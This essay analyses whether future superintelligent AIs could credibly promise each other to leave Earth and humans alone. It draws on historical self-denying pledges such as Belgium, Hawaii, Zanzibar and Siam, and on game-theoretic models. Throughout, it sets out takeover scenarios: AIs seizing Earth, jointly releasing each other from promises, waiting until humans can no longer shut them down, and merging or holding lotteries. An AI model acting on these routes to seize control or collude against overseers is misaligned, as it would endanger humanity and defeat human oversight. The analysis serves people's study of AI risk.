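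A tiny preference against humans could matter just as much, as Christiano acknowledges. An AI might mildly dislike people, or want a giant data centre specifically on Earth. In either case, the fact that it would give up little by sparing Earth would not protect humans.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares says that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. One reason, he argues in *Niceness is unnatural*, is that human kindness is full of particular details, and a very different mind that filled in those details differently would probably arrive at something humans wouldn't recognise as kind. He also thinks an AI with some concern for humans might remake them to suit its tastes, much as people who preserved a wilderness might alter it to end the suffering of wild animals.

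Neither Christiano nor Soares has much evidence. Christiano's examples all come from one species, humans, who have also wiped out many animals they could have saved with little effort. Soares gives good reasons to doubt that an AI would be kind in the human way, but these are weaker reasons to expect complete indifference. Developers train current systems on human writing and reward them for answers that people like, so a later system could well want something that involves humans, though not necessarily something good for them.

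An AI that is indifferent to humans might still spare them because others value them. The researcher Carl Shulman, who agrees with nearly all of Christiano's comment, adds that humans might be valuable for trade or science, and that an AI can't be sure how other powerful beings would react if it destroyed them. Greenblatt suggests that aliens might pay to keep humans alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but doing so wouldn't necessarily keep a promise about Earth.

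In Redwood Research notes that he describes as low-effort, Greenblatt estimates perhaps an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. Together these give him roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motivation exists and suffices. A reader who accepts the outline of his argument puts the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, so these estimates are very uncertain.

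One of Greenblatt's exceptions is a massive industrial race between AIs that fail to coordinate. An AI in such a race might sincerely prefer to spare humans but be unable to do so without falling behind. An agreement between A and B could help most in this case. It could keep competitive pressure from overriding slight goodwill toward humans, though it couldn't create goodwill in either AI.

### Keeping people alive and keeping the planet

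Much of the argument about how little the AIs would give up concerns human survival, which would take far less energy than sparing Earth. The online companion multiplies the roughly 100 watts a human body uses by 8 billion people to get 800 gigawatts, about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take perhaps a hundred times as much power in light, since crops store only around 1 per cent of the light they receive, but that is still less than a two-thousandth of the sunlight Earth gets now. An AI that wanted only to keep people alive could put them in a shelter with lamps and keep more than 99.9 per cent of that sunlight for other uses.

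An AI could save more resources by scanning humans and keeping them only as software. Greenblatt estimates in the Redwood Research notes that this might take a trillionth or less of the AIs' resources, while preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth. Both shares are tiny, but the thousandfold difference might matter to an AI that cares very little about humans.

Living humans also have to be watched, at least from the AIs' point of view.

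Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. Shulman replies in the same discussion that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with the humans themselves. He is probably right about the energy, but 8 billion people spread over the planet would be harder to guard than the same people in a shelter, and the guards would need access to anywhere that someone could hide a computer. A renunciation that kept AIs off Earth would rule out such guards, so A and B would have to accept some risk of a new competitor.

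None of these estimates includes human property, and respecting it could take much more from the AIs than sparing Earth would. Someone who owns shares in a company that builds solar collectors has a claim on part of the swarm, and that claim doesn't shrink as industry expands. If people still owned 10 per cent of such companies when the swarm was complete, respecting their shares would mean giving up a tenth of the income from the Sun's light, over 200 million times Earth's portion. Even if Earth alone is negligible, Earth and human holdings together are negligible only if humans own very little in space by then.

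A and B could give up less by leaving out those shares and allowing themselves some years of industry on Earth. Renouncing the rest would then take little sacrifice, but that doesn't show B that A will keep its promise. When only a billionth of the available resources is at stake, a slight reason is enough to make A keep its word or break it. B also has little reason to find out which A will do, because a rival that values Earth no more than A does would risk very little to defend it.

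## Past promises not to take territory, empty and inhabited

No AI has a record of keeping treaties, but states have often promised their rivals not to take some piece of territory, and some of those promises have lasted for decades. The best known concern the Moon, Antarctica and the deep seabed, where nobody lives permanently. States have also promised one another to leave particular inhabited countries alone, which is closer to what A and B would promise about Earth.

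### The Moon, Antarctica and the seabed

A *non-appropriation regime* is an agreement that no party may make a domain its own. The usual model is Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, under which no country can make the Moon, a planet or any other part of space its own, whether it declares sovereignty there, uses or occupies the place, or tries "any other means" (text published by the US Federal Aviation Administration).

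When the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had landed anyone on the Moon, and neither could be sure of getting there first. International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* describes the treaty as a way to stop the two from planting flags and claiming territory. Each gave up its own chance to claim the Moon so that the other could not claim it. Neither gave up any income, because nobody could make money on the Moon at the time. More than 110 countries have since ratified the treaty. The closest thing to a formal challenge came in 1976, when eight equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, which were already useful for satellites. Other countries ignored the claim.

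Today the pressure on Article II comes from plans to use space and its resources. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract in space, while denying that this gives the United States territory there. The Artemis Accords, American-led principles that 76 countries have signed, reflect the same view. Critics say this lets countries claim lunar resources against the spirit of the treaty. NASA now plans to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a lunar base, and Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, notes that SpaceX has told investors about factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar material. President Trump posted "The Moon Is Ours" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon*. In November he issued a proclamation on Americans' right to settle the Solar System, but Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American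 space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, points out that it gave no instructions to any agency.

So under its own reading of Article II, the United States can mine as much of the Moon as it likes without breaking the article. A and B should therefore not copy it, because under the same reading A could take all of Siberia's metals without claiming Siberia.

Seven countries had claimed territory in Antarctica before the Antarctic Treaty was written, and some of their claims overlapped. The United States and Russia made no claims but maintain that they have a "basis of claim", according to Arctic Portal's *The Antarctic Treaty Washington 1959*. The treaty, which twelve countries signed in December 1959, left these matters unsettled. In the United Nations text, Article IV states that nothing in the treaty is "a renunciation by any Contracting Party" of its existing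 claims. The article also forbids new or larger claims "while the present Treaty is in force", according to the University of Oslo's *The Antarctic Treaty*, and nothing a country does in Antarctica during that time can strengthen or weaken its position.

This freeze has lasted since 1961. The claimants give up very little under it, since Argentina can still print maps that include its slice of Antarctica, and other countries can still ignore them. The parties added a ban on mining in 1991, but nobody has yet had a strong commercial reason to test it. They also opened every station to inspection (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). If A and B froze their claims to Earth in this way, neither would have renounced anything, and when the agreement ended, their dispute would resume where it had stopped.

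The rules for the deep seabed go further than Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which does not mention companies or minerals. *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, part of the United Nations' 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, makes the seabed beyond national waters and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" (Article 136). Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty there, and no state, person or company may appropriate any part of it. All rights to the minerals belong to "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf.

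The United States never joined the Convention, although Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes that the country has treated the text as a statement of customary law. For decades its absence hardly mattered, because nobody could mine profitably under several kilometres of water. Then demand grew for the metals used in batteries. One zone of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of metal-bearing nodules. In January 2026 the American government finalised a rule to speed up permits for collecting them, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026).

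The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day. It wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres, some of it in areas where its sister companies in Naoero (Nauru) and Tonga hold exploration contracts with the Seabed Authority (The Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026). Conservation groups sued in September over how the government was handling the application (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether a country outside the Convention may issue such permits, but the timing is easier to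 interpret, since the serious challenge came when the nodules began to look worth collecting.

A promise about Earth would be much harder to keep. People live here, and the planet is already valuable. A and B would also be here from the start, so a promise to stay out would require them to leave.

The states that signed these treaties do resemble A and B in that each mainly wanted to keep its rivals from getting the territory. That motive was enough to protect the Moon in 1967, when it was not worth dividing. It may not protect a valuable place, because rivals who fear only each other can feel just as safe if they split the territory between them.

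### Promises about inhabited countries

Rivals have made such promises about inhabited places as well as empty ones. Several times in the nineteenth century, the great powers made a *self-denying pledge*, promising one another that none of them would take a particular inhabited country. They seldom did this for the inhabitants' sake. Each power would have liked the country for itself, but preferred that it stay independent rather than fall under a rival's control. A might have the same preferences about Earth.

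| Country and date | Who promised | Were the inhabitants a party? | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1839 | Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia | Yes | 75 years | Germany invaded, and other guarantors fought back |
| Hawaii, 1843 | Britain and France | No | 55 years | The United States annexed it |
| Central America, 1850 | Britain and the United States | No | 51 years | The two promisors replaced the treaty |
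| Muscat and Zanzibar, 1862 | Britain and France, with Germany joining over Zanzibar in 1886 | No | 28 years for Zanzibar | The promisors agreed to let Britain have Zanzibar |
| Samoa, 1889 | Britain, Germany and the United States | The king assented afterwards | 10 years | Germany and the United States divided it |
| Siam, 1896 | Britain and France | No | 45 years for the centre of the country | Siam lost outlying provinces by 1909, and Japan invaded in 1941 |

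Belgium's treaty demanded the most, because the five powers guaranteed the country as well as promising to leave it alone. The Samoan agreement was looser, since the three powers promised not to control the islands separately but supervised them together.

### A newcomer who promised nothing

In February 1843 a British naval captain, Lord George Paulet, occupied Hawaii without orders. A British admiral gave the islands back in July, and in November Britain and France signed a declaration about them in London. As transcribed in University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Novemaba 28*, the two monarchs note that Hawaii has a government able to conduct regular relations with other countries, agree to treat it as an independent state, and promise "never to take possession" of the islands. The wording left few loopholes, since it also ruled out a protectorate or possession "under any other form".

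Hawaiian envoys had gone to Europe to ask for recognition, but UK Parliament's *Declaration of Great Britain and France, relative to the Independence* lists only France and the United Kingdom as parties. Despite the declaration, a French admiral landed men at Honolulu in August 1849, wrecked the fort over a list of grievances, and sailed away. A protest in an 1849 newspaper, digitised by the National Library of New Zealand, quotes the 1843 promise in full. The promise did not forbid the raid, because France did not take possession of Hawaii.

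Britain and France never took possession of Hawaii. In 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the queen while American marines stood by. More than 21,000 people signed petitions against annexation in 1897, but the United States annexed the islands the next year. Britain and France, which had promised only not to take Hawaii themselves, had no obligation to stop anyone else and did not intervene.

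A third AI, C, could do to Earth what the United States did to Hawaii. C might be too weak to matter when A and B sign, or humans might not have built it yet. A and B could keep their promises while C took the planet. They might choose to resist C, but a promise not to take Earth doesn't commit them to defending it.

Britain and France tried to close part of this gap in their 1896 pledge about Siam. *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, the American ambassador's dispatch from Paris to Washington, contains the text, in which the two powers agree not to make any separate deal that would let a third power do what they had promised not to do. The clause barred each of them from using an ally as a proxy, and A and B would need something like it to keep each other from building a third system, C, for that purpose. But it could not bind third powers themselves, such as Japan, which landed troops in Siam, by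 then called Thailand, in December 1941.

### Promisors who release one another

Muscat and Zanzibar had one ruler until 1856, when the sultan died and two of his sons quarrelled over the inheritance. According to *Notes on the Zanzibar Protectorate*, the British governor-general of India separated the two territories in April 1861. France also had hopes in Zanzibar, and its consul preferred the local heir, Majid, because he thought Majid would be easier to influence than his brother in Muscat (Bennett, *France and Zanzibar, 1844 to the 1860s*, 1974). In March 1862 Britain and France promised each other "reciprocally to respect the independence" of both sultans. The declaration, reproduced in Henderson's *Précis of correspondence relating to Zanzibar affairs from 1856 to 1872*, does not define independence or provide a procedure for a breach.

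By 1890 Britain and France each wanted other things more than they wanted to keep their 1862 promise. On 1 July Germany accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar in a deal that also gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland. Two days later a member of parliament, Henry Labouchere, asked whether the protectorate depended on France agreeing to release Britain from its 1862 obligation. The minister replied, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that the two governments were in communication about it and he could say nothing more. In August France accepted the British protectorate over Zanzibar, and in return Britain accepted a French one over Madagascar.

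The sultan had accepted British protection in June, when the larger powers were already deciding his future. They settled their dispute over one inhabited country by making concessions over another. Madagascar's government had no part in either the promise or its cancellation, and French troops conquered the island in 1895.

The pledge about Zanzibar was not broken. It ended by *joint release*, meaning that the promisors agreed to drop a promise that protected someone else. Every power entitled to complain had consented, so Britain did not damage its reputation for keeping its word to other great powers. This matters for A and B because a breach by A would give B a grievance, whereas a joint release would leave only the humans with one.

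The same declaration lasted longer for Muscat, because Britain and France never agreed on compensation for releasing each other from it there. Britain never declared a formal protectorate over Muscat, but it still interfered there. In 1899 a British official named Brant wrote a memorandum on the declaration (*Mem*), and a few weeks later Britain threatened to shell the sultan's palace from warships unless he cancelled a concession to France. In 1905 a tribunal in The Hague interpreted the pledge in a dispute between Britain and France over whether ships from Muscat could fly the French flag. The sultan was not a party to the case.

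Samoa's independence ended sooner. In 1889 Britain, Germany and the United States recognised the islands as neutral and independent, and the Samoans' right to choose their own king. They then named the king themselves and obtained his assent to the agreement the following year. They also created the post of chief justice, with authority to settle disputes over the succession. When the king died in 1898, the chief justice ruled for a candidate whom many Samoans rejected. A war followed, and British and American ships shelled villages near the capital. In 1899 the three powers annulled their agreement. Germany took the western islands and the United States the eastern ones, while Britain accepted German concessions in Tonga, the Solomon Islands and West Africa.

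These bargains were not unusual. The UK Parliament's list of treaties includes an Anglo-French declaration of 1847 recognising the independence of Huahine, Raiatea and Borabora, three islands near Tahiti. In 1887 Britain agreed to give up that declaration as part of a settlement in which French troops left the New Hebrides, farther west. France annexed the three islands in 1888. According to a colonial paper in the National Library of New Zealand, Britain and France also had an understanding, still in force in 1883, that neither would take the New Hebrides. In 1906 they agreed instead to rule the New Hebrides together, and did so until 1980.

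These cases should trouble humans more than Hawaii's. The less A and B care about Earth, the less either would have to offer the other for permission to use it. Neither would ask if it had no use for Earth, but in the early years both would have a use for it, and they could agree to divide the continents between them.

### Losing the edges

The pledge about Siam covered only the middle of the country, an area defined by its rivers, chiefly the Menam, on which Bangkok stands. In the first article, Britain and France promised that neither would send armed forces there "without the consent of the other", so they could lift the restriction by agreement. They also promised not to seek any privilege there that was not open to both.

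The British prime minister, Salisbury, saw how people might read this, and on the day of signature he told his ambassador in Paris that Britain still recognised Siam's right to all its territory (*The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*). He had singled out the Menam valley because "it is the area which affects our interests as a commercial nation". Almost all British trade with Siam passed through it, and a new owner might have imposed high tariffs. The French ambassador in London, de Courcel, wrote that both governments meant to respect existing agreements with Siam.

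Within a week, the New Zealand Herald's *The Mekong Dispute* gave readers a different account, reporting that Siam would control the Menam valley and that "the rest is divided between France and Great Britain".

The newspaper's version was closer to what happened. In FCDO's *Declaration concerning Siam, Madagascar, and the New Hebrides* (1905), an agreement signed in April 1904, Britain and France confirmed their promise about central Siam and recognised British influence to the west of it and French influence to the east. Siam ceded Battambang and Siem Reap to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

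Before the 1896 pledge, France's 1893 treaty with Siam, printed in the Directory and Chronicle, had already barred Siam from building military posts in the eastern provinces of Battambang and Siem Reap and allowed it to keep only police there. The pledge did not change France's existing treaty rights. By 1907 Siam had little means of holding the two provinces.

Siam bargained from weakness, but it signed the cessions itself and received something for them, including a British railway loan and more authority over foreigners in its courts. Humans might make similar concessions to A and B, giving up a desert or an ocean in return for a firmer promise about the rest.

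Central America is a better precedent for cases where the parties making the promise are already on the territory. In the Clayton–Bulwer Treaty of 1850, Britain and the United States agreed that neither would occupy, fortify, colonise or rule any part of the region, where both hoped for a canal between the oceans. Britain already had a settlement at Belize, a protectorate on the Mosquito Coast and a hold on the Bay Islands off Honduras. The Americans thought Britain had promised to leave most of these places, while the British thought they had only promised not to take any more.

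The negotiators made things worse after the signing by agreeing, in an exchange of notes, that the treaty did not cover Belize "or its dependencies". In 1852 Britain declared the Bay Islands a colony, arguing that they were dependencies of Belize. Britain did not conclude treaties giving up the islands and the protectorate until 1860, and it kept Belize. A and B could have the same argument over every data centre and power station they were using when they signed, unless they listed each one with a date for leaving it.

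The treaty also did little about private citizens. In 1855 William Walker, an American adventurer, landed in Nicaragua with a small armed band, and the next year he made himself president. Central American armies drove him out in 1857. The United States had promised not to take Nicaragua, but Walker was acting as a private citizen. Similarly, a promise made by A might not cover an AI that A had built.

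The two powers replaced the treaty in 1901 because the United States now wanted to build and control a canal alone. In 1903 it supported Panama's secession from Colombia and took control of the canal zone. American marines occupied Nicaragua, one of the countries named in the 1850 treaty, for most of the years from 1912 to 1933.

### Open breach

In 1839 five powers signed a treaty with Belgium that guaranteed its independence and neutrality. In return Belgium had to stay neutral in other countries' wars. The promise faced a serious test in 1870, when France and Prussia, on either side of Belgium, went to war. Britain made a separate treaty with each of them, promising to fight beside it if the other entered Belgium, and both armies stayed out.

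By 1914 Germany had inherited Prussia's promise. Its plan for a quick victory over France required its armies to cross Belgium, and they invaded on 4 August. The German chancellor told parliament that the invasion broke international law and that Germany would repair the wrong once it had achieved its military aims. He thought Germany would lose the war if it kept the promise, but he did not dispute what the promise meant or claim that anyone had released Germany from it.

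Britain declared war the same day. Historians disagree about how much the treaty mattered, since Britain also wanted to keep Germany away from the Channel coast and prevent the defeat of France. But the government could point to an obvious breach of a clear promise, which helped bring a divided cabinet and public into the war.

The powers had guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality in 1867, and Germany invaded it two days before it invaded Belgium. No guarantor went to war for Luxembourg. The British government held that the guarantee was collective, so no guarantor had a duty to act alone. Luxembourg also mattered less to Britain's security than Belgium did, so it is hard to say how much the wording contributed. A and B should still avoid a text that lets each of them wait for the other.

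Belgium regained its independence in 1918, but the guarantee had not protected its people. German troops killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians in the first months of the war and occupied most of the country for four years. B's willingness to fight A over Earth would similarly help humans a good deal if it kept A from attacking, but perhaps not at all if A attacked anyway, because a war between A and B on Earth could kill everyone the promise was meant to protect.

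### Why some promises lasted longer

The places that stayed independent tended to be ones that a state which had promised not to take them also had a lasting reason to keep from its rival. Siam lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and British merchants did well there without British rule. Belgium lay across the sea from Britain. Samoa, which lost its independence, was much farther from the centres of power of the three states that had promised to leave it alone, and each could accept something else instead.

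Such promises also seem to have held better when the powers making them could use the country without owning it. The pledge about Siam kept Siamese trade open to both Britain and France. A and B would lose this reason to keep their promise, because renouncing Earth would exclude them from the planet altogether. They might instead trade with humans, if humans still made anything worth buying.

Strong wording and the inhabitants' consent are less clearly connected with a promise's survival. The promise about Hawaii was much more thorough than the one about Muscat and Zanzibar, but a power that never signed it took the islands. Belgium was a full party to a promise that held for 75 years, while the Samoan king assented to one that held for ten. Hawaii and Siam both had functioning governments, but only Siam stayed independent. Careful drafting and human consent may still be useful, but neither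 was enough where a strong power wanted the territory and no other strong power would stop it.

These few well-known cases cannot establish a rule. Britain signed all six of the main pledges, so they partly reflect the habits of one empire. Historians are also less likely to study promises that nobody ever wanted to break. Even for a single country, the causes are hard to separate. Jeshurun (1970), in *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam*, notes that writers have offered various reasons for Siam's escape from colonial rule. Siam's own diplomacy might have saved it without any declaration.

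AIs might also keep old promises better than governments do. Ministers retire, and new ones want different things. Officials also forget. In 1871 the British government in India had to ask London for the correspondence behind the declaration of 1862. An AI with stable goals and a perfect archive would have neither problem. But it would need to keep its word for much longer than any of these states did, since none of the six pledges lasted a century.

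The largest difference may be what happens after a promise is broken. Colonial rulers usually wanted the inhabitants as workers, customers or taxpayers. Many were treated brutally, but most of these peoples survived, and Western Samoa, Zanzibar and the New Hebrides became independent in the twentieth century. If an AI that had no use for humans broke its promise, it might leave nobody alive to reclaim Earth.

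## Whether the AIs would keep the promise

No court could enforce an agreement between A and B, so it would have to be self-enforcing. That depends on whether A would lose more from B's reaction than it would gain by seizing Earth.

### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose A would gain g, once, by seizing Earth alone. B would respond by ending all cooperation, which had been worth s to A in every period. A period could be a year. A may care less about next year than about this one, and δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. The loss starts in the next period and continues forever, so it adds up to

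δs + δ²s + δ³s + … = δs/(1 − δ)

A keeps the promise if

g ≤ δs/(1 − δ)

Suppose Earth is worth g = 1 to A and cooperation is worth s = 0.2 a year. If A's discount factor δ is 0.9, A would lose 1.8 in future cooperation by seizing Earth and gain only 1, so it keeps its promise. If δ is 0.8, it would lose only 0.8, so it seizes Earth. The threshold is δ = g/(g + s), or about 0.83.

A patient AI should pass this test easily, since it would discount something a year away by much less than a sixth. But δ also has to reflect the chance that cooperation will end for some other reason. If A thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year that B will collapse, merge with another AI or fall too far behind to matter, A's δ can't be higher than 0.8, however patient it is. Similarly, an AI that expects its goals to change has less reason to protect the prospects of a future self that will want something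 else.

Slow detection weakens the promise too. With δ at 0.9, A still keeps its promise if B would respond six years after a seizure, because the discounted loss is 1.06. If B would take seven years, the loss falls to 0.96 and A takes Earth.

The formula also assumes that neither AI knows when the cooperation will end. Suppose both know that year ten is the last. In year ten A has no future cooperation to lose, so B expects A to break the promise then. That leaves neither AI with anything to protect by keeping the promise in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. People in experiments usually cooperate until close to the end, so this argument should not be taken too literally, but it does give A and B a reason to worry about any date after which one of them will no longer need the other.

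The promise should become easier to keep over time, as long as A still needs B. Earth's share of all industry falls while trade between A and B would probably grow, so g shrinks relative to s.

When the condition holds, A and B could keep the promise, but they might not, because distrust can also sustain itself. If A expects B to seize Earth next year whatever A does, A may as well seize it first.

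### When the AIs break the promise together

B would lose by carrying out its threat to stop cooperating, which makes the threat less credible. Once A has seized Earth, it could offer B half the planet to keep cooperating, and B might well accept. The two could also agree to this split before A seizes Earth.

If all n AIs seize Earth together, each gains g/n. None of them has a grievance, so they go on cooperating and nobody loses s. The promise would hold only if

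g/n ≤ 0

which is never true while Earth is worth anything to them. With two AIs and the figures above, each gains 0.5 and loses nothing. Patience makes no difference. An AI with a δ of 0.999 would never seize Earth alone at these prices, but it has no reason to refuse a partner. Britain and France disposed of their promise about Zanzibar in much this way in 1890.

So a joint seizure has to impose some other loss, larger than g/n, on at least one AI whose consent the others need.

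The AIs might quarrel over how to divide Earth, although it is easy to divide and an AI that gets the worse half can take compensation in space. A quarrel would protect humans only if the AIs foresaw it and left Earth alone to avoid it. If they discovered their disagreement after they had begun taking Earth, they might fight over the planet with humans still on it.

Fear of precedent could do more to hold the AIs to their promise. Suppose five AIs would each gain 0.2 from a joint seizure, and each has holdings worth 100. If the seizure adds more than a one in 500 chance that an AI will be the next to lose its holdings, that AI's expected loss exceeds its gain. This threshold falls as the AIs' holdings in space grow. This is the strongest version of Assadi's argument that AIs would protect human property to keep their own safe.

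The argument fails if the AIs see robbing humans as a special case. Britain, France and Germany divided most of Africa between them without concluding that their own homelands would be taken next. Portugal, a weaker coloniser, had more reason to worry. In 1898 Britain and Germany secretly agreed how they would share out its colonies if it could not keep them. The plan was never carried out, but it suggests that the weakest of the five AIs would be the one to object to a joint seizure, and its objection would be the easiest for the others to ignore.

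A partner that cares about humans might refuse outright. If B values an intact Earth at h, A would have to offer B something worth at least h to get its consent, so no bargain is possible if h is larger than A's gain, g. Once the AIs have abundant resources in space, B would need to care only slightly about humans for this to hold, but before then it would need to care more. B also has to be strong enough that A can't go ahead without it.

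Finally, humans might be able to retaliate, for example by cutting off power to data centres. A and B can't cancel that threat by agreement between themselves, but it won't last indefinitely.

### Leverage that humans would lose

Humans can demand a promise while they can still switch AIs off, but the AIs would have to keep it after humans had lost that power.

Political scientists have studied this problem in relations between states. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that they may hide their strength and bluff. Another is that a growing state can't credibly promise not to exploit the power it will have later. On this account, war results from the lack of a believable promise, not from the rival's growth alone.

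Suppose control of Earth is worth 1 a year, and both humans and A have a δ of 0.9, so permanent control is worth 10. Suppose also that humans have a 60 per cent chance of shutting A down if they try today, and that each side would lose 1 in the attempt. The attempt is then worth 5 to humans and 3 to A. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave humans 6 and A 4.

Suppose that in a year humans will have no chance of winning. A can immediately hand over at most this year's output, worth 1. It would have to deliver the other 5 later, when humans could no longer force it to. Humans who understand this will reject the offer and fight, although both sides would have preferred the split.

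Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different causes of war. Speed matters in the example too. If the humans' chance fell by only five percentage points a year, they could take this year's output and still have a fight worth 4.5 to them next year. Together these are worth 5.05 today, slightly more than fighting now. They would reason the same way each year, so there would be no war, but they would eventually have no chance of winning and would depend on A's promise just as completely. For humans, a gradual loss of power is safer than a sudden one only if they use the time to obtain something that will still protect them afterwards.

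The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states facing superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk that one would attack a rival that was about to build it.

The same problem exists between A and B. If A's industry is growing faster, B may decide to attack while it can still win. A first-strike advantage has a similar effect, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain in their account of Powell's work, because an AI that holds back gives that advantage to its opponent. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005) also lists the burden of maintaining peace among the reasons that rational actors fight. A and B might have to arm against each other for as long as both exist, and one war could look like it would take fewer resources.

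Leventoğlu and Slantchev criticise the theory for not explaining how fighting solves the problem unless one side wipes out the other. This is a fair criticism when applied to states, which usually survive their wars, but it is less reassuring about AIs, because one of them might intend to wipe out its rival.

### Giving away the high ground

Powell's argument also covers bargains over things that will affect later bargains. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for land and islands near Leningrad. The Finns feared that giving up this territory would make the next demand harder to resist. They refused, and the Soviet Union invaded.

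Space is a concession of this kind. Whoever controls it has great power over Earth, even though humans may think they are giving AIs something empty that they weren't using. The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a related case against human expansion into space in *Dark Skies* (2020), which Kenneth Roy, a retired engineer, reviewed for the website Centauri Dreams. Deudney argues that weapons in orbit could hit any point on Earth within minutes. A country that can deflect an asteroid from Earth can also direct one towards it, and the techniques for making a dead planet habitable could also be used to sterilize a living one.

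Roy thinks Deudney overstates the danger. He points out that aircraft, cruise missiles and torpedoes can deliver nuclear weapons without going into space, so control of orbit might not decide a war. This is a reasonable reply about wars between countries, but it gives humans little comfort in a conflict with AIs, because a cruise missile can't reach a factory orbiting near Mercury.

Roy exaggerates in the other direction when he calls a space shuttle travelling at a tenth of the speed of light a "planet killer". At that speed, a hundred-tonne craft would carry the energy of about 11,000 megatons of TNT, thousands of times less than the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs. But an AI could send a heavier craft, or block Earth's sunlight by moving solar collectors in front of the Sun.

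Roy argues that human settlers would have a strong reason to protect Earth, since their habitats would probably need fresh supplies of plants, animals and microbes from it. AIs wouldn't need these supplies, so the usual hope that colonies will stay attached to Earth doesn't apply to AIs.

Human leverage and the AIs' temptation to take Earth would both be falling. The risk would be greatest in any years when humans had already lost their leverage but the AIs still wanted the planet.

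### How an AI could bind itself

An AI may be able to bind itself to a promise in ways no government can, such as by changing its own goals. If A rewrote its goals so that it preferred to leave Earth alone, g would fall to zero or below and the promise would hold at any δ. A would also not want to reverse the change, because doing so would work against its new goals.

A would first have to know how to do this. Gatlen, a blogger who wrote a long response to *AI 2027*, thinks an advanced AI's values may be too entangled with the rest of it to extract and move. He gives a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99 per cent accuracy, though he says this is intuition. Adding one preference about Earth might also be much easier than copying a whole set of values. B would then need to verify that A had made the change, which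 would require some form of mutual inspection.

The wording of the new goal matters more to humans than to either AI. A could make itself want to "keep the agreement with B" or to "leave Earth alone", and either would satisfy B. But the first goal would still let A and B release each other from the agreement and divide the planet. If they adopted the second, neither would want to divide it. Each AI has a reason to choose the first, because it wants to stop the other from acting alone but gains nothing by giving up the option of acting together later. Unless one of them cares about humans, or "leave Earth alone" is easier to install or check, the AIs could solve their own trust problem and leave humans as exposed as before.

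A and B could instead hand their power to a successor they design together, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*. Gatlen doubts that this would work between unequal partners and thinks they might prefer to fight. The weaker AI could not tell whether the stronger one was cheating on the design. They would also have to combine two sets of values that may be incompatible, and finish before humans became suspicious or someone else built a stronger system.

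He suggests a lottery as an alternative. Suppose open conflict would destroy both AIs half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40 per cent of the time and DeepCent's AI 10 per cent. They could instead agree to delete one of the two at random, with odds that double each one's chance of survival, to 80 per cent for Agent-5 and 20 per cent for its rival. But as Gatlen says, the loser would have to accept being deleted, and there is nobody stronger than both AIs to enforce the agreement.

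If the lottery worked, it would be a disaster for humans because it would leave one AI with no rival, as a merger would. Earth would survive either outcome only if someone built its protection into the remaining AI's goals.

A less drastic method is to hand over something valuable. Medieval rulers gave their sons as hostages. A could deposit an asset worth b with B, to lose if it seized Earth. It would then keep the promise if

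g ≤ b + δs/(1 − δ)

With δ at 0.8, the loss of future cooperation is 0.2 less than the gain, so a deposit worth 0.2 would just be enough. The deposit needn't grow as A's empire grows, because the shortfall it covers is measured against the value of Earth.

A copy of A would be a poor hostage because A could keep backups. The best deposit is something valuable to A that B couldn't use. If B could use it, B might falsely accuse A of a breach in order to keep it. An expensive array of collectors that only A can operate, but that B can destroy, might work.

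A deposit that A leaves with B would not deter the two from seizing Earth together, because they would return each other's deposits when they agreed to do it. Humans would have to hold the deposits, and in the two-AI example each deposit would need to be worth more than the 0.5 that each AI gains from the seizure. Humans would also have to be able to destroy the deposits long after losing the power to defend anything else. It is hard to think of a suitable asset, because the AIs would take anything on Earth along with the planet, and anything in space would be where AIs are stronger.

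### Copies and successors

An AI that binds itself does not thereby bind the systems it may later become or build. Among states, a new government usually inherits the old one's treaties. Germany accepted that it had inherited Prussia's promise to respect Belgium's neutrality, but invaded anyway. B will therefore care more about whether A's successor has the same reasons to keep the promise than about whether it accepts the promise.

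An AI can lose those reasons if it splits up. Suppose A becomes ten copies whose aims have diverged, and they share the benefits of cooperating with B equally, so each gets 0.02 a year. At a δ of 0.9, a copy that seizes Earth for itself gains 1 and loses future benefits worth only 0.18. A had good reason to keep the promise at that δ, but each copy would need a δ above 0.98.

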